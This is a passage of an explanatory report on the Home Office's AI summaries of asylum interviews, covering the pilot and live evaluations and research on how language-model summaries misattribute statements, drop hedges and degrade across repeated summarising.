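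The lawyers who wrote the legal opinion criticise the test on slightly different grounds, as they understood the Home Office to have compared only whether the two groups reached similar outcomes. That seems to understate what Calibre measures, since it scores errors in the casework as well as the likely outcome. Their broader objection still holds, because nobody measured whether the summaries had picked out the material facts. A reviewer could measure this by listing the material facts in a transcript before seeing the summary, then checking which ones reached the summary and the decision. The decision could still be sound if the summary omitted a fact but the caseworker found it in the transcript.

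The Home Office also looked into the risk of over-reliance. It interviewed 11 users after the second phase, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But a user who never noticed that a fact was missing couldn't report the effect of the omission. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was small, and recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

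### The argument over reading everything

Ministers rely heavily on the caseworker's duty to read the transcript. Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament in a written answer on 28 April (*Asylum*) that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes about a claimant before deciding. Norris added that regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. A caseworker who follows the rule will read about the men who asked for the claimant by name, even if the summary leaves them out.

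The Open Rights Group legal opinion questions whether this fits with the promised savings, since it is hard to see how any time is saved if a caseworker has to go through the entire transcript carefully to verify the summary. It suggests that caseworkers probably rely on the summaries to a material extent, and points to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too much. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the 23 minutes were spent reviewing the transcript, so time is saved only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

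That goes a little too far. The pilot's figures imply that caseworkers with summaries still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, two thirds of the usual time, so they hadn't stopped using it. Some may have needed only a reminder. In Tuckett's 2025 survey, 73% of decision-makers said they always or often applied an "interview-decide" model in their unit, which presumably means that the officer who conducts the interview also decides the claim. Such an officer might reasonably read the transcript faster with a summary.

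A caseworker who takes over a colleague's file cannot correct the summary from memory of the interview. Handovers are unlikely to be rare, since Tuckett found an annual attrition rate of 42% among decision-makers. Decision-makers are also under pressure to work quickly. Of those surveyed, 84% said that senior managers prioritised quantity of output, and only 2% said quality.

Reading the transcript is also different from checking the summary against it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, complain that caseworkers are not obliged to check the AI's text against its source. A caseworker can read all 50 pages without noticing that the summary has merged the soldiers with the men at the door, particularly if they read the summary first.

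The legal opinion proposes clear guidance that caseworkers can't rely on the summary alone, technical measures that make them view the original material, and an audit trail of each stage. It also argues that claimants should see the summary before the decision. This seems the most useful suggestion, because the claimant already knows what she told the interviewer and can notice a missing arrest without searching the transcript. Illingworth points out that claimants may currently correct the interview record but can't see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, wrote in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claim.

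The opinion argues that this secrecy is probably unlawful because it is procedurally unfair. It also argues that the Home Office has a duty to make adequate enquiries into the tool's accuracy, and that a decision could be open to challenge if the caseworker relied on a summary that omitted or misstated a material fact. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which doesn't bind the Home Office as a court ruling would. If caseworkers read and weigh the whole transcript, the argument based on missing facts becomes much weaker, but the complaint that claimants can't correct the summary remains.

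### Results after the rollout

In another answer under the same title, on 20 April 2026, Norris replied to a question about error rates with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%, although the second measures confidence. He said the tool had not yet gone into operational use, which it did on 27 April.

The Home Office then had subject matter experts check 203 summaries between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first review. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 without a published result. Summaries that failed or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The campaigners therefore give two failure rates for the sample, 22% after the first review and 15% after the second.

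Both are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the Home Office appears to have changed the test.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Technical specialists | Subject matter experts |
| Summaries checked | All, number unpublished | 203 |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Failed | 9% | 22% at first review |
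| Faulty summaries removed before use | Yes | No published requirement |

In September 2026 the Home Office described its marking form in a freedom of information response, which Illingworth quotes. One of the form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't make a summary fail. A summary that leaves out the brother's arrest could pass if the rest is accurate and the reviewer still finds it useful for orientation. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary.

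The two results therefore can't establish that ACS became less accurate. The model may also have changed, since the Open Rights Group called it GPT-4 in its January briefing and GPT-4o in later publications. The Home Office hasn't shown that its 203 summaries were a random sample of the live output, either. Even so, a failure rate between 15% and 22% is high for a document about somebody's fear of persecution, especially when the test is lenient about omissions and most summaries reach a caseworker without an expert checking them.

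The experts checked only a small share of the summaries, but the exact figure is uncertain. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts it at 0.3%, but the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate assumes about 70,000 summaries over four months, based on an average of 17,515 cases handled per month. That total may well be too high, because the same case could count in several months and not every case handled will have needed a new summary. The backlog of cases awaiting an initial decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. For comparison, the Home Office's internal target is to sample 2% of asylum decisions.

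The same publication lists among its findings that ACS summaries have no quality assurance, which is hard to reconcile with the expert checks it also reports. It would be fairer to say that there is no routine check on each summary. Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. Illingworth reasonably treats the low number as evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries, since people underuse voluntary reporting systems and caseworkers can only report errors they notice.

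The hoped-for efficiency hasn't appeared in the overall figures either. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the campaigners calculated that initial decisions per month since April 2026 averaged about 42% fewer than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all affect those numbers, so they don't show that ACS slowed anyone down. A saving of 23 minutes per transcript would also be hard to see in a process that takes months.

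Further details of the pilot may stay private. In June, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of AI tools for asylum applications, because the information concerned the formulation of government policy and had been provided in confidence.

In October 2026 the Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend ACS and its companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises information about claimants' home countries. The group also asked for an independent audit. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspector had asked the group for more information while choosing the next year's inspections, but would not confirm which topics were being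 considered. The inspector pointed to an earlier finding that one tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. That tool was Asylum Policy Search, and only six of the 252 decision-makers in the inspector's 2025 survey had used ACS. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations. Caseworkers were still using the summaries in late October.

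## How a statement changes owner or certainty

A summary can get every event right and still change who vouched for it, or how sure they were. A caseworker who checks the summary could miss this, because they will probably look for wrong dates and invented events. Suppose a woman says of her sister, "She told me he hit her," and the officer's report reads "He hit her." The woman now looks like an eyewitness, but a prosecutor who calls her to court will discover that she didn't see it happen.

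Changes like this can happen in several ways, some of which leave almost every word intact.

### Why the source goes first

Speakers often make clear how they know something. Linguists call phrases like "I saw" and "she told me" evidential markers, while hedges such as "I think" and "about" show how sure the speaker is. Some languages mark the source on the verb. A Turkish speaker who saw a man arrive would say "geldi", while one who only heard about it or worked it out would normally say "gelmiş". Both can be translated as "he came", so an account given in Turkish can lose its source when it is interpreted into English, before any software summarises it.

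English speakers often put the source in a separate clause, which is easy to remove. "She told me he hit her" is still a complete sentence without "she told me", but not without "hit". The source clause is therefore an obvious cut for anyone shortening the text, and probably for a language model too. Markers of source and certainty are also repetitive. A careful witness might say "I think" thirty times in an hour, and a summary that kept all thirty would be tiresome to read. A prompt that asks for the key facts makes these cuts more likely, because "he hit her" looks like a key fact and "she told me" doesn't.

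### Words under the wrong name

An officer remarks, "He'd been drinking, then," and the woman answers, "I couldn't tell you." If the diarisation software attributes both sentences to her, the summary may read, "She said he had been drinking."

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a recorded meeting. One person said "I can explain it", a second said "Yeah", and a third asked the first about annotating some code. The speech software merged all three remarks and attributed them to the second person. A summary of that transcript could wrongly report that she had offered to explain. The paper describes a system that lets people correct such labels during the meeting. In a simulation where a language model played the participants, the system cut confusion between speakers by 53%. A witness could make the same corrections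 if somebody showed her the labels.

Having a language model repair the labels afterwards is riskier. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of language models in policing in England and Wales, cites research in which models not trained for the task added new errors.

Models also move words between speakers even when the transcript is correct. For *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) hired two linguists to check summaries of short everyday conversations by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something inconsistent with the conversation. Of the two models' errors about who or what a sentence referred to, 58% credited information to the wrong source. For BART, an older type of summariser, the figure was 5%, and most of its errors of this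 kind were confused pronouns or nouns. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show that newer models misattribute more often overall. But a misattributed statement can read normally, so it may be harder to notice than a confused pronoun, which often makes a sentence look odd.

A larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, still had the problem. For *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked the model's summaries of 192 written conversations between a person and an AI assistant. In 24% of the summaries, the model mixed up the speakers or put their turns in the wrong order. These conversations had only two participants, who were correctly labelled throughout, so an interview with both sisters and an officer would probably be harder.

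Quotation marks make a wrong attribution more convincing, because readers take them as a guarantee of the speaker's exact words. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, includes a test of how accurately AI assistants quote. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then assessed 2,709 answers. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

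The AI assistants reworded or made up some of the quotations. A union leader had said her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT correctly reproduced a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" but attributed it to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister as the speaker.

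The 12% figure can't be used to predict how often a model would misquote a witness, because a news assistant has to find and combine several articles, whereas a model summarising an interview has the one relevant text in front of it. But the assistant made the mistake about the minister even though the right name was in the source, so a model could make the same mistake with a transcript.

It is also unclear whether quotations had improved since the BBC's earlier study, because the earlier figure counts quotations and the later one counts answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of quotations from BBC articles in the earlier study were altered or missing from the cited article. Answers did improve on a related problem in the BBC's own evaluations, where the share with significant problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3% in about six months.

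### The officer's suggestion

An officer asks, "Was he angry when he left?" and the woman replies, "I suppose so." The summary reads, "She said he was angry when he left." The speaker labels are correct and she more or less agreed, but the officer chose the word "angry", and she might never have used it herself.

Human report writers had this habit long before AI, as the Swedish and Norwegian studies of police interrogations found. A model given the full transcript could easily avoid it by writing "Asked whether he was angry, she said she supposed so." But this takes a few more words, and a model prompted only for the witness's account has little reason to include the question.

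Ramnath and colleagues count a question rewritten as a statement as one form of "changed meaning", but give no separate rate for it. They also tested whether other models could detect the errors, using a measure on which guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73% on mixed-up speakers, but they scored only 55% and 52% on changed meanings. The researchers suspect that the models accepted changes that the study's annotators did not. That would be a serious weakness in a tool for checking witness statements, because "I suppose so" and "yes" can lead to different decisions.

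Officers can also introduce suggestions after the interview, through the prompt. If an officer tells the program to emphasise how frightened the woman was, the draft may dwell on a fear she barely mentioned. Calder and colleagues warn that if nobody can produce the prompts, a court may question whether the statement gives the witness's version of events or the officer's.

### Hearsay that reads as fact

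A full version of the opening example would be "The woman said that her sister told her that he hit her." This sentence attributes the claim to both the woman, who spoke to the officer, and her sister, who spoke to the woman. A summary can lose either attribution.

Ramnath and colleagues found that 20.8% of the summaries presented something a speaker said as a fact, which they call viewpoint distortion. In one of their examples, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary states that it began looking one up, although nobody knows whether it did. In the same way, a suspect's "I was in bed by nine" could become "He was in bed by nine." The researchers consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in a conversation between, say, a bank and its client.

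A first-person witness statement can safely omit the outer layer of attribution, because the reader already knows that everything in it comes from the witness. But if "my sister told me" is omitted, the reader cannot recover it. The 20.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a drafting tool would turn hearsay into apparent eyewitness evidence.

Hearsay can also have more than two layers. In one answer that the EBU and BBC examined, Gemini stated a claim about Elon Musk's motives as fact and cited a Wikipedia page. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a newspaper article behind a paywall. An officer would face much the same problem with something a neighbour told the sister, but could ask the woman where it came from while she was still at the door.

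### Inferences in the witness's voice

The woman says, "He took my phone, and I couldn't ring anyone until he went to work." The summary reads, "She said he took her phone to stop her calling for help." That may well be why he took it, but she didn't say so. A lawyer could later ask her to explain how she knew his motive.

Ferracane and colleagues call this circumstantial inference. It accounted for roughly 38% of the errors in the language models' summaries, compared with 1% in BART's. In one conversation, Greg asks Betsy to collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 refers to Johnny as "their son". The researchers think such guesses can be reasonable in casual conversation, but contrast them with inferring that a patient has diabetes because the patient and doctor discussed blood sugar.

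The evidence closest to testimony comes from *Whose Story Gets Told?*, in which Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three language models summarise 154 interviews with Americans about the main chapters of their lives. One Black interviewee talked about growing up in Black communities with limited exposure to positive interactions with white people. In one summary, this became "hatred for white people". Someone who read only the summary would attribute the model's interpretation to the interviewee.

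Three psychology researchers who worked with the interviews rated the accuracy of eight interviews' summaries. On a scale where 3 meant mostly accurate and 4 meant entirely correct, the best model averaged 3.1 and the other two 2.7. All three models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the interviews to a commercial service. Today's leading models might make fewer such errors, but a police force that keeps its recordings on its own computers for similar reasons could also use a small model.

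First-person drafting makes this kind of error harder to see. Calder and colleagues describe a statement, generated in a trial by Hertfordshire police, that contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair". Nobody had described the woman during the interview. The description was invented rather than inferred, but a reader would take either as the witness's own evidence.

An entailment check may pass a valid inference even if nobody said it. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) uses finer labels, which separate valid inferences stated explicitly in the text, valid inferences left unstated, contradictions, and sentences the text neither supports nor contradicts. With labels like these, a reviewer could ask the woman about the sentence on the phone before she signs, even if it seems a fair reading of what she said.

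### Lost and added doubt

If a woman's statement "He left at about ten, I think" becomes "He left at 10 p.m." and a camera shows him leaving at 10:20, she looks unreliable, although her actual words fit the footage reasonably well.

The most detailed evidence on lost qualifications comes from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that broadened a result by turning a finding about the people in a study into a claim about a whole category of people, by changing a past-tense result to the present tense, or by turning a description into a recommendation.

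Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The number was 65 in ChatGPT-4o's summaries, 89 in Llama 3.3's and 31 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the number. With that instruction, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

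For 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical review service. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT and DeepSeek models as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether claims went beyond the original, and didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified.

These rates don't carry over to testimony, because an account of one evening doesn't lend itself to general conclusions as a research abstract does. The cause may also be partly specific to science. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or experts did. But the same change of tense can turn one incident in testimony into a habit, as when "He shouted at me that night" becomes "He shouts at her". Subbiah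 and colleagues found a similar broadening in a summary of a personal account. A man described early academic success before his addiction, but the summary stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction.

More recent models still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. A language model graded each conclusion from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the benchmark with the most reports, 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol were materially misleading by this measure, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages may be too high,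 since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the grader's flags in a sample.

The two studies measured different tasks, so they can't show whether models have improved. Claude did best in the first study but worse than the GPT models in the second, which suggests that a good result for one company's models may not last or extend to other tasks.

Singha Roy and colleagues also found a way to reduce the problem. GPT 5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, with both models relying on search results for the rest. The researchers had each model write its reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both.

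| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT 5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Like search results, a summary may omit the original caveats, so a model that drafts a witness statement from it may never see them. The model would probably do better with the transcript and an instruction to keep the witness's doubts, though nobody tested that here.

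Models can also add doubt. "He hit me" may become "She claims he may have hit her", where "claims" hints at disbelief and "may have" makes her sound unsure. "She said he hit her" would be accurate. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that "performed" hesitancy, meaning wording that sounds cautious without a real basis for caution, was about twice as dense in texts by language models as in texts by either expert or non-expert humans. The comparison didn't involve summaries, so it doesn't show how often models weaken what a source said. Extra caution also doesn't cancel out an overstatement, as Peters and Chin-Yee noticed that many of the overbroad claims contained words like "may" and "suggests".

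### Several witnesses in one voice

A woman says, "I heard a bang." Her sister says, "I saw him go, but I didn't hear anything." A summary of both interviews reads, "The sisters heard a bang and saw him leave." Each event now appears to have two witnesses instead of one, and the summary omits that the second sister heard nothing. A prosecutor might charge the man because the sisters appear to corroborate each other.

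Singha Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern in research reports, where systems combined findings from separate sources into a conclusion that no source had tested. In one example, three techniques could each make a model cheaper to run in some settings. The report concluded that using all three would keep a huge model fast, although no source had tried the combination.

Witnesses can also lose their separate voices when each has their own document. Calder and colleagues point out that officers at the same incident often already write formulaic statements. If a language model then rewrote those statements, they could become almost identical, and a defence lawyer could suggest that the officers had colluded. The researchers predict this risk but did not measure it. If it happened, even truthful, independent statements would lose some of their value as evidence.

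### Why a similarity score misses the change

Developers often evaluate summaries by measuring how similar they are to another text. A common measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. In the version that Subbiah and colleagues used for the life stories, the score is

ROUGE-1 precision = words in the summary that also occur in the source / all words in the summary

Suppose the source is "The woman said the sister saw the man leave the house." A summary that reads "The sister said the woman saw the man leave the house" swaps the eyewitness and the person repeating her account. But all 11 of its words occur in the source, so it scores 100% on word overlap. A related measure, ROUGE-L, accounts for word order by finding the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. It still gives the false summary 9 out of 11, or 82%.

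An accurate summary might use different words, such as "According to the woman, her sister watched him go out." Only three of its ten words ("the", "woman" and "sister") occur in the source, so it scores 30% on both measures. A developer who chose between the two summaries by score would pick the false one.

BERTScore, which Subbiah and colleagues also used, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it can count "watched" as close to "saw" and would give the accurate summary a fairer score. But it matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, so the swapped version would probably score highly too.

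Lost hedges are just as hard to detect with ROUGE. If the woman says "He left at about ten, I think" and the summary reads "He left at ten", the summary scores 100% on both versions because all its words appear in the source in the same order.

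## What repeated summarising does

A single summary can drop a hedge or credit a statement to the wrong person. If somebody writes a report from that summary, and somebody else writes a briefing from the report, each document repeats earlier mistakes and may add new ones.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied the human version of this process in *Remembering* (1932). In his serial reproduction experiments, one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich et al., 2025) reports that the stories became steadily simpler and their meaning shifted. A language model has the previous text available and doesn't have to remember it, but like Bartlett's participants, it has no access to earlier versions unless somebody supplies them.

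### Why later steps can't restore an account

A result from information theory called the data processing inequality sets a limit on such chains. Call the original record S and the text after n steps Sₙ. The mutual information I(S; Sₙ) measures how much reading Sₙ reduces a reader's uncertainty about S. If each step uses only the text before it, then

I(S; Sₙ) ≤ I(S; Sₙ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ I(S; S₁)

So the fourth text can't contain more information about the recording than the third. As Acharjee and colleagues emphasise, the inequality also holds when no information is lost, as when a step copies its source word for word. It therefore can't be used to predict how much a chain will lose.

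A model can still write a true sentence that the previous text didn't support. If a summary leaves out who saw a man leave a house, the model might add that a relative saw him, and happen to be right. But that detail comes from the model's general knowledge rather than from the witness, and a reader can't distinguish it from her testimony.

The inequality stops applying as soon as a step can consult the recording.

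### One statement through four steps

Suppose the woman on the doorstep had said a little more:

"I was in the kitchen, so I didn't see him. I heard a door bang about ten, I think. My sister was upstairs. She told me she saw him leave, maybe with a bag. He'd been shouting before that, but I couldn't make out what."

In this invented example, each document uses only the one before it.

| Step | Text | What changed |
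|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary of the transcript | "The woman was in the kitchen and did not see him. She heard a door bang at about ten. Her sister, who was upstairs, told her that she saw him leave, possibly with a bag. He had been shouting earlier, but the woman could not make out the words." | Gone: "I think" |
| 2. Case summary | "The woman heard a door bang at about ten. Her sister saw him leave, possibly with a bag. He had been shouting earlier." | Gone: where the sisters were, that the woman didn't see him, that the sister's account came through her, that she couldn't make out the words |
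| 3. Police report | "The witness reports that a door banged at about ten and that he left with a bag after shouting." | Gone: the sister, "possibly" |
| 4. Prosecutor's briefing | "The witness saw him leave with a bag at ten after an argument." | Gone: the bang, "about". Added: that she saw him, an argument |

The briefing contradicts the recording, in which the woman says she didn't see him. But it was fairly natural for its author to assume she had, because the police report mentions only one witness and describes the man leaving with a bag. The omissions at steps 2 and 3 made the false statement at step 4 much more likely.

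A reviewer who compared the briefing with the police report would probably query the argument but might accept "saw him leave" as a fair paraphrase. Nothing in the police report would lead them to the sister.

### The arithmetic, and where it fails

If each step keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, the detail survives four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A hedge that each step keeps with probability 0.5 survives all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

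Together, the two figures mean that a detail that starts with a hedge reaches the fourth text with its hedge 4% of the time, reaches it as a plain statement of fact 62% of the time, and is lost 34% of the time.

Real steps aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Details that survive one summary tend to be the kind that any summariser would keep, so they are more likely than average to survive the next. But one omission can also cause another. Once the sister has been left out, there is no reason to mention that she was upstairs.

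Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. They also fed the paraphrases back in for further rounds. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The figure after five would have been 67% if every paraphrase had carried the same independent chance of raising certainty and nothing had reversed it. In the scientific sentences, most of the changes happened at the first step.

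A detail's position in the text can also affect whether it survives. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a running summary that a model rewrote after each session with a user. At session 8, a line about the user's favourite skincare brand was 40% of the way through the summary. By session 30 the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line was 93% of the way through. The next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the program cut off the end of each one, and the line disappeared. At session 50 the only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece. A social worker's case summary, updated after every visit, could lose a child's remark in the same way and keep a similar one from a sibling.

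### A hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the most detailed test of what survives repeated summarising. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 elements, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges. They gave the article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A fresh copy of the model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

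On average, 8.8 of the 26 elements (34%) survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Roughly two thirds of the elements had gone after 20 steps, whereas about 19% would have gone if every step had removed the same share. After step 20, the number of surviving elements stayed close to nine.

At the end, the researchers asked the model to present the information to a human reader. The average barely changed, rising from 8.7 elements to 8.8. This is expected from the data processing inequality, since the model had nothing from which to recover the missing elements.

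Few police or asylum files pass through close to 100 steps, so the first steps matter most. Ghafouri and Ferrara report how many steps each type of element took to fall to 50% survival, which gives a rough picture of the first five steps.

| Type of element (number in the article) | Steps until half had gone | Position at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges (2), claims (3) | 1 | Half or more gone |
| Quotations (2), percentages (4), durations (1) | 1 to 3 | Half or more gone |
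| People's names (3), dates (4), vote count (1) | 7 to 57 | More than half left |
| Place (1), organisation (1), sum of money (1), quantities (3) | Over 100 | More than half left |

The "claims" were statements such as a councillor's view that the timetable was unrealistic. A witness statement put through such a chain would therefore probably keep the street and the names for five steps but lose much of what people had said and how sure they were. The categories are very small, though, and a survival rate of 100% for places means only that "Riverside" was still there every time.

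Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deleted information rather than replacing it. The final texts they showed to readers don't fully support this. In the original article, Councilman Robert Tran opposes the plan, says the budget is likely to increase and points to an earlier parks project that ran 40% over budget. The final version mentions neither Tran nor the parks project, and turns his comparison into an unattributed forecast of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" on the libraries. It also dates the start of the work to January 2024, although the original gives no year.

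A short post about changing jobs was distorted more badly. The author wrote that March 15th was their last day at the old company. In the final version, March 15th was the start date of the new job, and "a user" was looking for housing near a light rail line, which the author had never mentioned.

These results can't be used as an error rate for testimony. The instruction to give "the important parts" doesn't define them, so it is poorly suited to a witness statement. The article was also invented, and Ghafouri and Ferrara list legal testimony among the subjects that still need testing.

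They also used only one model, and models differ in how much they compress. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) asked three models for brief descriptions of 100 news articles. GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen-3.5 133 and Gemini-3 146. GPT-4.1 also lost more facts than the other two in several of the paper's tests of discussions between AI agents, and the researchers suspect its brevity contributed.

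### Certainty, viewpoints and fear

Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten short texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolute certainty), the originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, they had all moved to about 4.4. Relayed the same way, one witness's "I think it was him" and another's "I'm certain it was him" could end up sounding about equally confident.

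The researchers scored certainty only every ten steps, so this test can't show what happens in a short chain. Belem and colleagues measured shorter chains and found that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The difference between the two results may come from the task, since Belem and colleagues' models had to preserve the meaning of one sentence rather than pick out what was important.

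Hearsay seems especially likely to lose the wording that shows how far to rely on it. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kwon of the notes that AI systems save from conversations for later use. Notes drawn from hearsay in conversation lost this wording in 55% of cases, compared with 7% for notes drawn from business email.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, call the point on which texts converge an *attractor*, and offer a way to measure its pull. They ran 50-step chains with six models, starting from 20 texts, and scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a straight line:

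final value = a + s × starting value

If s is 1, differences between the starting texts survive in full, and if s is 0, all the texts end up in the same place. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the texts towards an attractor at a / (1 − s), whose strength Perez and colleagues define as 1 − s. In the sweetener chains, the gap between the most and least confident texts fell from 4.81 points to 0.60, which implies an s of very roughly 0.1.

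They also found that a model's first output is a poor guide to its output at the end of a chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. A police force that tested drafting tools only on single summaries could likewise choose one that does worse than the others in a chain.

Viewpoints also lost their attribution. One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts set out three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three survived 100 steps. The version they later showed to readers was a numbered list of "trade-offs", none of them attributed to anyone. If something similar happened to the notes of a child protection meeting, a disagreement between a mother and a teacher might become "two factors to consider".

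Minor points lost more detail when they shared a text with other arguments. An argument about the environmental benefits of denser housing kept 34% of its key terms when relayed alone, but only 14% when relayed with three others. A long asylum interview contains many minor points, some of which may matter to the decision.

In one test, emotion mostly survived 100 relays but was often lost when the text was then rewritten for a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote several posts about moving to Seattle for a new job, each dominated by one emotion. After 100 relays, a language model still classified 96% of the anxious texts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry. When the researchers then asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader, only 27% of the anxious texts and 59% of the angry ones kept their classification, and most of the others now read as hopeful. The posts were melodramatic,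 so a sober account might fare differently, but a similar loss would matter in an asylum claim, which depends on fear.

### How readers rated the relayed texts

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either the originals or the final versions. People who read the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the final version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councillor who had doubted the timetable.

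Readers nevertheless trusted the relayed texts more in the sweetener test. On a seven-point scale, trust in the information rose from 3.6 to 4.3 for a heavily hedged text and from 3.2 to 4.4 for a very assertive one. Readers also found the author's level of confidence more appropriate. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the originals were deliberately extreme and most people would probably prefer something in between. The assertive text presented its claims as an "irrefutable fact", and the hedged one hardly made a claim.

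The original cautious text mentioned only "scattered observations" and suggested that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The relayed version cited "recent research" and reported that people who use sweeteners typically eat more later in the day. Readers who found the relayed version more convincing were responding partly to made-up evidence that the chain had added.

The readers did notice some of the damage. They felt less well informed by the relayed news article and found the relayed emotional posts less genuine. The original text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker scored 6.5 for presenting both sides fairly, and the relayed version scored 4.5. The relayed texts had all gone through 101 steps, so the ratings can't show whether people would notice any damage after two or three.

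### People compared with models

Human chains also distort accounts, and Acharjee and colleagues compared the two directly. They collected more than 200 paragraphs from sources including news, medical abstracts and legal case summaries. Five people in turn summarised each paragraph in 50 to 60 words, seeing only the previous summary. Language models did the same task in five-step chains of their own. The researchers proposed three measures, all of which should be low:

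- Information Degradation Rate (IDR) is the average of 1 − similarity between each text and the one before it.
- Meaning Preservation Entropy (MPE) is the sum of −p log p over all the facts, averaged over the steps, where p is the estimated probability that a step preserved a given fact.
- Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index (CHPI) is the average of 1 − the probability that a text follows from the original, as judged by an entailment check.

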